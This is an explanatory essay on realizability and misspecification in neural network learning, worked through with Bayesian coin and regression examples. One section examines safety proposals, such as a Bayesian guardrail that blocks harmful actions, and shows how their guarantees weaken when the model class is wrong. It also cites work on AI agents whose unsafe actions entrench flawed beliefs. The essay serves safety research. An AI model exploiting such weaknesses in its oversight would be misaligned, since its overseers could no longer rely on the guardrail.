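# Whether trained neural networks operate in a realizable or misspecified regime

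## What "realizable" and "misspecified" mean for a trained network

In statistics and machine learning, a learning problem is realizable when the process that generates the data is among the possibilities the learner considers. The problem is misspecified when the learner leaves that process out or makes a false assumption about how the data arrive. Many guarantees about learning, including some that safety researchers hope to apply to powerful AI systems, hold only in the realizable case. It is hard to say whether these guarantees carry over to neural networks, because a network comes with no explicit list of possibilities and researchers use the word "realizable" in several senses.

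### Hypothesis classes and perfect fits

The set of possibilities is the learner's hypothesis class. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting whether papayas on an island are tasty from their colour and softness. One possible class is the set of all rectangles in the colour-softness plane, where each rectangle predicts "tasty" for the papayas inside it. The learner tries some papayas and picks a rectangle that agrees with them. The problem is realizable if some rectangle makes no errors on any of the island's papayas. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that anyone could guarantee such a rectangle exists, since two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different. Without that guarantee, the learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best rectangle, which may still make many errors.

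For a neural network, the class is the set of functions that some setting of its weights expresses, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They add that training may only ever converge on part of that set, so training may be unable to reach some functions that the network can express.

The networks that puzzled theorists are overparameterized, meaning that they have enough weights to fit their training data exactly in many different ways. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network fitted the real training labels perfectly and classified 86 to 89% of new images correctly, depending on the training settings. When they retrained it on random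 labels, it fitted those perfectly too, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.8%, which is chance. A perfect fit therefore shows that the class is rich, but it is almost no evidence about whether the class contains the truth. Large language models are often not overparameterized, as Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

In general, no test can determine from data alone whether a class is realizable. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) gives a short proof using a class with a single function, which predicts 1/2 for every input. In the first case, each label is a fair coin flip, so 1/2 is the best possible prediction and the class is realizable. In the second, a fixed function, picked at random, assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so the constant prediction is off by 1/2 everywhere and the class is misspecified. If there are so many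 inputs that the sample almost never repeats one, no algorithm can tell the two cases apart much better than by guessing. Real problems have more structure than this, and data can provide evidence about them, but only together with assumptions about that structure.

### Priors, posteriors and the cost of being wrong

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a prior weight, which is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis before seeing any data. Suppose a drawer contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone takes one out without showing the learner which it is, and the learner gives each possibility a prior weight of 1/2. The coin is flipped and lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to heads, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights, called the posterior, are 9/14 for the biased coin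 and 5/14 for the fair one. To predict the next flip, the learner averages the two coins' predictions by posterior weight, which gives heads a probability of about 0.76. This average is called the posterior predictive, and it need not match the prediction of any single hypothesis.

KL divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with one distribution when another is true. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened.) Using the fair coin's predictions for the 90% coin adds 0.53 bits of loss per flip. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that each independent observation also shifts the log-odds between the truth and a rival by their KL divergence on average, so twenty flips of the 90% coin would typically put the odds in its favor above a thousand to one. Now suppose the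 coin is really a 70% coin, which the drawer was not supposed to contain. The fair coin is 0.12 bits per flip from the truth and the 90% coin is 0.22, so the fair coin is the best approximation in the class. The posterior will settle on it, and the learner will become nearly certain, wrongly, that the coin is fair.

### Three meanings of "realizable"

In learning theory, a problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that zero error is relative to a distribution over inputs. The hypothesis only has to agree with the truth on the distribution's support, the inputs that can actually occur. If all the training photographs show streets in daylight, night scenes lie outside the support, and a hypothesis that is wrong about all of them can still have zero error. Diochnos's own theorems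 have to hold under any distribution of inputs, so he adopts a stricter convention, which requires the class to contain a function equal to the truth everywhere.

For Bayesians, the truth is realizable if the prior gives it positive weight, however small. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, gives this as the usual meaning and notes that game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth".

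A prior can give the truth some weight but too little to be useful. A Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight, a bound MIRI explains by comparing hypotheses to experts who earn trust. If the truth has a weight of 1/1024, the predictor loses at most 10 bits to it over all time. If the weight is 2 to the power of minus one billion, the bound allows a billion bits, and perhaps no application lasts long enough for the guarantee to be useful. Realizability therefore has a third, quantitative sense, in which the truth's weight must be large enough for the amount of data available. Wilson states a generalization bound that contains the same logarithm, divided by twice the number of examples. That bound doesn't require the truth to have any weight, only that some hypothesis fits well and was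 not too improbable beforehand. When a hypothesis with non-negligible weight predicts almost as well as the truth, the problem is approximately realizable, which may be enough for practical purposes.

### The class, the prior weights and the sampling assumption

A learner can have the wrong hypothesis class, a poorly weighted prior, or a false assumption about how its data relate to later cases. These errors do not correspond exactly to the meanings above.

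Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, use a plot of monthly airline passenger numbers to distinguish the choice of model class from the choice of prior weights within it. Given a choice of a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of order 10,000, most people pick one of the simple curves for fear of overfitting. The true process is probably outside all three classes, but the largest polynomial class is the best choice because it includes the other two as special cases and comes closest to the truth. It also needs a sensible prior on its coefficients, one that favours simple curves without ruling out the rest. If the prior weights are poorly placed, a learner may be very slow to find the truth even when its class contains it.

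In experiments run for another purpose, Zhang and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network with 1.7 million weights, about the size of the image network above. It also fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. On new images it got 52% right, while the image network, trained with the same aids switched off, got 86%. Both classes could reproduce every labelling tried, so most of the gap must come from which of the many perfect fits each network tends to produce. That tendency plays the role of the prior weights.

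Nearly every theorem makes the sampling assumption, so it is easy to overlook. In its standard form, the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the cases the network is later judged on come from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. It fails under distribution shift, such as when a network trained on one hospital's scans is used on scans from another hospital with a different machine.

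A network can fail on new inputs even when its class contains the true function. Suppose the true function is the absolute value of x, and a small network has hidden units that compute max(0, z). Two hidden units are enough to express the function exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If every training input lies between 0 and 10, the absolute value fits the data without error, but so do x and max(0, x), which the network can also express. Training may produce any of the three. At an input of −3 they predict 3, −3 and 0, so the training data leave the prediction there underdetermined. Moving to such inputs is a covariate shift, because the inputs change while the relation between input and output stays the same.

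More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would Bayesian inference on its own. The three functions give identical predictions for positive inputs, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor and does not change the prior odds between them. A Bayesian average would at least show the disagreement by spreading its probability over 3, −3 and 0, while a single trained network gives only one of these answers.

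### A coin with the wrong kind of pattern

Misspecification can be mild or severe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on learning when the truth is outside the class, illustrates both with one learner that predicts coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. After n flips with h heads, averaging over the posterior gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is heads, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. For example, after seven heads in ten flips, the probability is 8/12, or about 0.67.

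If the sequence does come from a coin with a fixed bias, the problem is realizable and the prediction converges to that bias. (With a continuous range of biases no single value has positive prior probability. The condition has to be that every interval around the true value has some, and Bengio and colleagues caution that convergence over uncountable sets of hypotheses is a delicate matter.)

Now suppose the sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails. No coin in the class does this, and the learner will never detect the pattern. Its prediction converges to 1/2, the best approximation in the class, which matches the long-run frequency of heads. The error is harmless for someone who cares only about averages, but someone betting on single flips loses one bit per flip relative to a rival who has spotted the pattern.

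The third sequence comes in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Laplace's rule gives the following at the end of each run.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Predicted probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
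| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

The prediction swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. It is most wrong at the start of each new run, when the learner gives odds of about two to one on the side that won't come up during that run. The prediction crosses back over 1/2 only about a third of the way through the run. Since the runs keep doubling in length, the stretches of error double too. The learner has no best approximation to converge to, because the frequency of heads never converges.

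By the end of a long run, the learner's total log loss still averages about 0.92 bits per flip, slightly better than the one bit per flip it would have lost by predicting 1/2 throughout. This follows from the bounded loss property, which holds whether or not the truth is in the class. But the learner does not converge, so its stated probabilities are not a reliable guide to what happens next. A test based only on average loss would miss this failure.

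It is also unclear whether the class or the sampling assumption is at fault. Both patterned sequences violate the assumption that flips are independent. But every hypothesis in this class is a coin with independent flips, so one could equally say that the class is too small. A learner that also considered alternating sequences would have found the alternating one almost at once. How we classify a failure therefore depends partly on what we count as a hypothesis, which is unsettled for neural networks.

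### Two learners in one network

A modern language model involves two learners. The first is the training procedure, which adjusts the weights. Its hypotheses are the functions that different weights produce. The second is the trained model, which can learn from a prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a good model continues with "maison", having inferred from two examples that the task is translation into French. This is in-context learning, and it takes place within the forward pass, the computation that leads from prompt to output. On a Bayesian reading, the hypotheses are the tasks that the prompt might be an instance of, and the prior over them is the pretraining task distribution, the mixture of tasks from which the model's training sequences came.

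The coin example shows how a problem can be realizable for the training procedure while the forward pass faces a misspecified one. Suppose a network is trained on many sequences of flips, each from a coin whose bias is a fresh uniform draw. The best possible predictor for this data is Laplace's rule, so the training problem is realizable if some setting of the weights expresses the rule. Suppose training finds that setting, and the network is then given a prompt in which each run of heads or tails is twice as long as the last. This task is outside the support of the tasks it was trained on, and even though the network is perfectly trained, its predictions will swing between 1/3 and 2/3, as those of Laplace's rule do.

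Training can also be misspecified when the task in a prompt is realizable. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, take the steady gains from training larger models on more data as a sign that the processes behind the data are more complex than the models, and they call this misspecification. On that view, the class of models that a language model's training can produce does not include the process that generates human text. A particular prompt may still pose a simple task, such as translating common nouns, that is well within the range of tasks the model can infer.

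### Guarantees that depend on the answer

Some ambitious proposals for safe AI assume realizability. Bengio and colleagues derive upper bounds on the probability that an action causes harm, for use in a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. They state that the bounds depend on the true theory having nonzero prior weight. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that learns by Bayesian updating, whereas real systems use gradient descent. Alignment researchers have argued at length over whether we can learn anything about networks from such results.

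Later work explicitly moves from ideal learners to neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior predictive over theories of the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for a predictor of this type. They list a "realizable model class" among their requirements and give every causal model in the class positive prior weight. In support, they argue that the language in which the models are written is general enough to include computer code of unrestricted length, so it should be able to express every known scientific model.

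That is a reasonable argument that the truth is in the hypothesis class and has nonzero prior probability (a "grain of truth"). It does not show that this probability is large, since the intended prior decreases exponentially with description length. The argument also concerns the ideal posterior, whereas a deployed system would be a network that approximates it. The paper concedes that even the ideal posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior".

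*Epistemic Traps* (2026) instead assumes misspecification. It takes a theory from economics about agents that act optimally on a misspecified model of the world and applies it to agents built on language models. On this account, the agents' unsafe actions produce biased data that confirm the flawed model behind those actions, so more experience can entrench an error. In the realizable setting of Bengio and colleagues, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the truth.

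## What theory predicts in each case

Evidence about a network's hypothesis class and prior weights has to come from its behavior. Statisticians know in some detail how a Bayesian learner behaves when the truth has positive prior weight and, less completely, when the truth is missing from its hypothesis class. The two cases differ in how much loss the learner accumulates, what it converges to, whether altering Bayes' rule can improve it, and what happens when the inputs change. These predictions apply to exact Bayesian learners, so a network that violates one may be misspecified, or it may not be doing Bayesian inference at all.

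### Total excess log loss

Suppose a learner's prior gives weight w to the true distribution P. Before any data arrive, the probability M(x) that the learner assigns to a whole sequence of observations x is an average over hypotheses, and one term in that average is w times P(x). The other terms cannot be negative, so

M(x) ≥ w · P(x).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log P(x) + log(1/w).

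The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The left side is therefore the learner's total log loss, and −log P(x) is the total log loss of someone who knew the truth from the start. The excess, which is the difference between the two, is at most log(1/w). With w = 2^−100 it is at most 100 bits, whether the learner makes a thousand predictions or a trillion. The derivation doesn't assume independent observations, and the inequality holds for every sequence.

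*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on Bayesian learning in very general environments, derives the same bound for the average over sequences, along with its consequences for individual predictions. The expected excess at each step is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so later predictions cannot reduce the expected total. If that total is at most 100 bits, at most 10,000 predictions can have an expected excess of 0.01 bits or more. When the truth is deterministic, the number of errors is also bounded. Each time the learner predicts the wrong symbol, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the true sequence at least halves. That probability can never fall below w, so a learner with w = 2^−100 makes at most 100 errors.

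When a prior is spread over a continuum, no single hypothesis has positive weight, and the excess usually grows, but slowly. Laplace's rule gives any sequence of n flips at least 1/(n + 1) of the probability that the best-fitting coin gives it. Its excess over the true coin is therefore at most log2(n + 1) bits, which is under 10 bits after 1,000 flips and under 20 after a million. According to Jeon and Van Roy, if the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the learner's expected total excess equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data, which is the number of bits the data provide about that quantity. For an unknown mean with a standard normal prior, measured with noise of variance one, this is half of log2(n + 1) bits after n measurements, or 5 bits after 1,023.

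Under misspecification, the learner's excess loss over the truth has no such ceiling. In an example where the drawer again holds a fair coin and a 90% coin, but the flips come from a 70% coin, the bound still holds relative to each coin in the drawer. The learner's total loss is therefore never more than one bit above the fair coin's. But the fair coin's loss is 0.12 bits per flip higher than the true coin's, so the learner's excess over the truth is roughly 119 bits after 1,000 flips and 119,000 bits after a million.

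Proportional growth is typical when every hypothesis stays some fixed distance from the truth, but it isn't inevitable when the truth merely has zero weight. Suppose a learner's class contains every coin with a rational bias, and the actual coin's bias is irrational. The truth is outside the class, but some hypotheses are arbitrarily close to it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* works through a similar case for a learner with Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. Even for a coin whose bias no program can compute, the average gap between this learner's predictions and the true probabilities goes to zero, so its loss curve looks much like that of a learner in the realizable case.

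To look for this sign in a network, an experimenter measures the loss on each new observation before the network adapts to it, then adds up these losses. For in-context learning, the sum runs over successive positions in the prompt. For training, it runs over the batches in a single pass through the data, using each batch's loss before the weights change. Subtracting the true predictor's total loss leaves the excess, which should flatten in the realizable case and grow linearly if the class stays a fixed distance from the truth.

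The subtraction is only possible when the experimenter generated the data. For human text, nobody knows the loss of the true process. If a language model's learning curve levels off, the model may have reached the irreducible randomness of the text, or only the lowest loss its class can achieve. Varying the model's size helps, because if a larger model levels off lower, the smaller one had not reached the irreducible level. Jeon and Van Roy analyze a misspecified case in which an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer generates the data, while the learner's prior covers only networks of some finite width. They find that the best way to use a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and data in proportion, up to logarithmic factors. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same relationship in real language models in 2022. This gives the misspecified account some support, but it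 is only one relationship, and a real network can also stop improving because of how it was optimized.

### What the learner converges to

A bounded excess suggests that the learner's predictions must approach the truth. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved something stronger, the merging-of-opinions theorem. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that any event to which the learner gives probability zero must really have probability zero. A positive prior weight w on the truth guarantees this, because the learner then gives every event at least w times its true probability. Under this condition, the learner's beliefs about the entire future, given what it has seen, approach the true conditional probabilities in total variation with probability one. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, including events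 that extend over an infinite future. For example, if the true distribution rules out ravens that aren't black, a learner with a grain of truth will approach certainty that it will never see one.

The proof in QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of the data's probability under the truth to its probability under the learner's distribution. Under the learner's distribution, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. When the truth has weight w, the ratio can never exceed 1/w, and a bounded martingale must converge. If the truth really generates the data, the limit is also above zero. As the ratio settles, new observations stop favouring either distribution, which can only happen if the two make nearly the same predictions.

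The lecture also illustrates how demanding this sort of convergence is. Two learners watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89, and both spread their prior over all biases. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their beliefs about the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to this coin, even though the next-flip predictions converge. A spread-out prior gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, which is certain under the true coin, so absolute continuity fails.

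*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging in the strong sense. The weaker kind, which concerns only the next few observations, probably matters more for networks, since no one measures a network's predictions about an infinite future.

A trained network is also a single hypothesis, whereas the theorem as applied to a Bayesian learner concerns an average over many. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) considers a learner that keeps only one hypothesis at a time, the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If the class is countable and contains the truth, this learner's predictions also converge to the true ones in total variation. Averaging is therefore not essential, but the result may not apply to trained networks, because gradient descent may not find the shortest description.

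Merging covers only what the learner observes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for agents. If an agent follows a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever. Suppose an agent can play slot machine A, which it knows pays out half the time, or slot machine B. It gives a weight of 0.8 to the hypothesis that B pays out 10% of the time and 0.2 to the hypothesis that B pays out 90% of the time. It therefore expects B to pay out 26% of the time, and if it cares only about the next payout, it will always play A. It predicts A's payout rate correctly, but if B really pays out 90% of the time, it never finds out, even though its prior gave that hypothesis a weight of 0.2. A network trained on a fixed dataset chooses no actions, but convergence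 likewise covers only the kinds of inputs that the data contain.

When the truth is outside the hypothesis class, the posterior cannot converge to it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. That set may contain more than one hypothesis, so the posterior need not settle on a single best approximation, and Berk gave an example in which it never converges to any limiting distribution.

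A fair coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner considers only two coins, one with a 25% chance of heads and one with a 75% chance, and gives them equal prior weights. Both are equally far from the truth, at 0.21 bits per flip. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the learner's odds are 59,049 to one in favour of the 75% coin. Later it will become just as sure of the 25% coin, and it will keep switching between the two forever, as more data increase its confidence without improving its accuracy.

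Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, give conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the best approximation. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, the prior must put enough weight close to the best approximation, and the class must not be too complex, by a measure of complexity adapted to misspecification. The rate of concentration depends on the last two conditions. One of their applications is relevant to networks trained with squared error, which amounts to assuming normally distributed noise. A Bayesian who makes that assumption can still recover the right regression function when the noise is not normal. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show through examples that the usual condition, that the prior gives some weight to every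 neighbourhood of the target in KL divergence, is not sufficient for concentration under misspecification.

The pattern of the errors that remain after a great deal of data can indicate which regime a network is in. If the network has converged to the truth, the remaining errors are noise that no model could predict from the inputs, but if it has converged to a best approximation, they have structure. In the alternating coin sequence, for example, each error that Laplace's rule makes can be predicted from the previous flip. Agreement between separately trained networks is much weaker evidence of convergence to the truth than it may seem, because learners that share a misspecified class can all converge to the same wrong answer.

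### Temperature

Tempering changes how much the data count in Bayes' rule. Before multiplying a hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood, the probability it gave to the data, the learner raises the likelihood to some power η:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (likelihood)^η.

Raising the likelihood to the power η gives the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and leaves the learner at its prior when η = 0. In the drawer with the fair coin and the 90% coin, a single head multiplies the odds on the 90% coin by 1.8 when η = 1. With η = 1/2 the factor is 1.34, and with η = 2 it is 3.24, as though the learner had seen the same head twice. The temperature is 1/η, so a cold posterior has η above one. Some researchers instead raise the whole posterior to the power η, which also sharpens the prior when η is above one.

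If the model class, prior and likelihood are all correct, tempering the posterior should not improve predictions on average. When the truth is drawn from the prior and the data are generated as the likelihood specifies, the next observation, given the data so far, follows the posterior predictive distribution. Any other prediction has a higher expected log loss, and the difference is the KL divergence of the posterior predictive from that prediction. A network's posterior at temperature one, if computed accurately, should therefore do at least as well on average as any colder or warmer one.

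Several faults can break this, and not all of them involve the class. Suppose a learner assumes normal noise with a variance of 4 when the variance is really 1. Raising its likelihood to the power 4 gives the same posterior for the mean as the correct likelihood, so a cold posterior repairs the error exactly. If someone has accidentally entered every observation twice, the sampling assumption is false, and the right power is 1/2. Poor prior weights can have a similar effect. If the 90% coin is the true one but has a prior weight of only 1/1000, the ordinary posterior needs about 19 flips on average to reach even odds, while a learner with η = 2 needs about 9. So if tempering improves a network's predictions, something is wrong, but the improvement alone doesn't identify the fault. Researchers have run this test on networks, and the results depend a good deal on how they computed the posterior.

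The best-known demonstration that ordinary Bayesian inference can do badly under misspecification uses curve fitting. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) drew inputs uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1 and gave each an output of zero plus normal noise. They then replaced about half of the points with noiseless points at exactly (0, 0). The learner considered polynomials of every degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. Its class still contained a good approximation, the constant function zero with an intermediate noise level. This was the best hypothesis in the class in both KL divergence and squared error, and it had substantial prior weight because it was the simplest.

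With 100 data points, the posterior favoured wiggly polynomials and predicted poorly, even though the extra points lay exactly on the correct curve. The predictions became good again when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the likelihood to a power of about 0.4, and also when the learner saw only the noisy points, for which its assumption about the noise was true.

In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used 50 or 100 input variables, of which only four affected the output. When the noise assumption was true, ordinary Bayesian inference performed excellently, and adding irrelevant variables did no harm. When half the points were noise-free, it had large squared errors, chose models that were too complex and made overconfident predictions. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think this strongly suggests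 that it would never recover with infinitely many variables. They did not prove this, but Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem.

This failure is compatible with the log-loss bound because the learner predicts with a mixture of many polynomials, and a mixture can behave differently from all of its members. The plausible polynomials nearly agree at zero, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere. Their average is therefore narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which matches the real noise fairly well. No single hypothesis in the class can do this, and the mixture's log loss is lower than that of the best one. The learner achieves this by putting its weight on polynomials that are individually bad, which worsens its curve and its squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen advise that ordinary Bayesian inference is fine for anyone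 who cares only about log loss.

They therefore choose the power that minimizes the average log loss of single hypotheses drawn from the posterior. This loss is high when the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree. The method picks a smaller power when the model is wrong and does little harm when it is right. The usual Bayesian choice, which minimizes the log loss of the mixture, tends to give a power close to one and doesn't help.

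The example may not carry over to networks. It called for a warmer posterior, with a power below one, whereas temperature became a topic in deep learning because colder posteriors did better. Grünwald and van Ommen also describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data cause similar trouble. The example does show that a model class can be realizable as a set of curves but misspecified as a set of probability distributions. Its class contained the true regression function but was wrong about the noise. A network trained with squared error could easily be in the same position.

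### When the inputs change

A common worry about covariate shift is that a model fitted to the old inputs has optimized the wrong thing, since its training loss measures performance in the wrong place. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for many well-specified models the worry is unfounded. Maximum likelihood, which simply picks the parameters that give the training data the highest probability, needs no correction and no data from the new inputs. With n training examples and d parameters, its excess loss on the new inputs is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most a constant times

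Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training inputs (the source) and the new inputs (the target). Fisher information measures how tightly a given kind of data constrains each combination of parameters. The trace in the formula is large when predictions on the new inputs depend on parameter combinations that the training data hardly constrain. Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which implies that no algorithm trained on the same data can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

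In one example, a linear regression with d inputs, the training inputs have mean zero and variance one, and the new inputs have the same variance but a mean at distance a from zero. The trace is then a² + d. With ten inputs, the trace is 10 without a shift and 110 with a shift of distance 10, so the learner needs about eleven times as much data for the same accuracy, but the error still goes to zero as the data grows.

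The theorem assumes that the true relation belongs to a known parametric class, the loss is reasonably smooth, its slope and curvature on the sample are close to their averages, and the sample is large enough. It also assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum and that I_S is invertible, which means that the training data constrain every combination of parameters at least a little. It does not require the new inputs to resemble the old ones. Ge and colleagues contrast this theorem with a result by Ma and colleagues (2023) for certain nonparametric classes, where plain maximum likelihood is provably not the best method under covariate shift even though the class contains the true relation.

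If the class is misspecified, the best approximation depends on the distribution of inputs. Fitting a straight line to y = x² shows how much this can matter. When the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the best line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180. On [1, 2], the same line has an error of 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times as large. The best line for [1, 2], y = 3x − 13/6, has an error of only 1/180, so the limits of straight lines don't explain an error that large. More training data from [0, 1] would not fix it, because the fitted line would still converge to y = x − 1/6.

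The class of quadratics contains the true function. Without noise, any three different points on [0, 1] determine the curve, so the fit is correct everywhere. With noise of variance s², the fitted curve has an expected squared error of about 3s²/n on [0, 1] and about 255s²/n on [1, 2]. Reaching the same accuracy on [1, 2] therefore takes 85 times as much data, but the error does go to zero as n grows, whereas the line's error there never falls below 241/180.

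When the old and new inputs overlap, the learner can reduce the harm from misspecification by multiplying the loss on each training example by the ratio of the new density to the old density at that input. Examples typical of the new inputs then count for more. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and the new ones are uniform on [1, 2]. The best unweighted line is y = 2x − 2/3, with an error of 16/180 on the new inputs. Weighting discards the points below 1 and recovers y = 3x − 13/6, with an error of 1/180. If the training inputs were only on [0, 1], weighting could not help, because there would be no examples on [1, 2] to weight. Ge and colleagues prove that if the density ratio is bounded, weighting can find the best approximation for the new inputs in cases where plain maximum likelihood converges to something else.

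Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000, as Ge and colleagues report, that when the model is well specified and there is enough data, plain maximum likelihood is the most efficient of all the weighted estimators. If a class is well specified and the data determine its parameters, weighted and unweighted training should therefore converge to the same predictions, though the weighted version will be noisier. If the two converge to different predictions, the class is misspecified. Several groups have tried reweighting on networks, but networks can fit every training point exactly, which complicates the comparison.

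### Inputs that the data leave underdetermined

As the absolute value example showed, a realizable learner can still be wrong on new inputs, and its errors there can look much like a misspecified learner's. We can enlarge the quadratics by adding the term c · max(0, x − 1), which is zero up to x = 1 and then changes linearly when the new parameter c is nonzero. The enlarged class still contains the true function, with c = 0, but changing c has no effect on predictions on [0, 1]. With unlimited noise-free data on [0, 1], the three classes compare as follows.

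| Class fitted on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| Quadratics | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratics plus c · max(0, x − 1) | 0 | c²/3, for whatever c the learner has |

In the last row, the learner has perfect loss on the training inputs, but the theorem of Ge and colleagues doesn't apply because I_S is not invertible. If the learner produces a single answer, some feature of its training procedure determines c. If c is 2, the error on [1, 2] is 4/3, almost the same as the straight line's, so one could not tell from these two errors alone which learner was misspecified.

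This makes the theorem hard to apply to overparameterized networks. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that we can treat them as approximately well specified. But enlarging a model so that it can represent the truth also tends to add functions that differ only where there are no data. Having more than one best setting of the parameters is a problem when those settings make different predictions on the new inputs. Ge and colleagues extend their result to phase retrieval, where a set of parameters and its negative fit equally well. This is not a problem there because the two make identical predictions everywhere. Ge and colleagues leave the case without a unique minimum or an invertible Fisher information as an open problem.

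An experimenter can partly distinguish the two kinds of failure by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points. If their predictions match on the training inputs but differ on the new ones, the data don't determine the new predictions. If they all give the same wrong answer, the class may be misspecified, or the prior weights may favor the same wrong function among those that fit the data. A few examples from the new inputs can distinguish these two explanations. They would quickly determine c in the last row of the table, whereas no straight line fits both intervals well.

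### The martingale property

Each prediction so far assumes that the learner is Bayesian, and part of that assumption can be tested without knowing the truth. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, introduce the test with the example of a drug trial. Halfway through a trial of 100 patients, a company asks a language model to fill in the outcomes of the remaining 50. The model has received no new information, so on average the invented outcomes should not change its prediction for any given patient. This is called the martingale property, and a learner has it if its predictions stay the same on average when it draws samples from them and treats those samples as data.

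Laplace's rule has the property. After seven heads in ten flips, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the learner invents the next flip using that probability, it gets heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 8/13. The weighted average of the two predictions is still 2/3. A rule that exaggerates majorities, predicting heads with probability h²/(h² + t²) after h heads and t tails, does not have the property. After the same ten flips it gives 0.845, and one flip drawn from its own prediction raises this to 0.858 on average. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucination".

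The martingale property applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor that treats an unlimited sequence of observations as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over independent processes. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a predictor that violates the property cannot be a Bayesian of this sort. However, a predictor that has the property may still fail to be exchangeable.

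Passing the test is no evidence of realizability, because the test doesn't use the true distribution. Laplace's rule passes it on the alternating sequence, and the learner whose class contains the fair coin and the 90% coin passes it on data from a 70% coin. Failing the test doesn't show that a class is misspecified either, since a predictor can have the truth in its class and still update incoherently. Tests on language models have found violations in some settings, which are evidence about whether in-context learning is Bayesian rather than whether its implicit prior is a good one.

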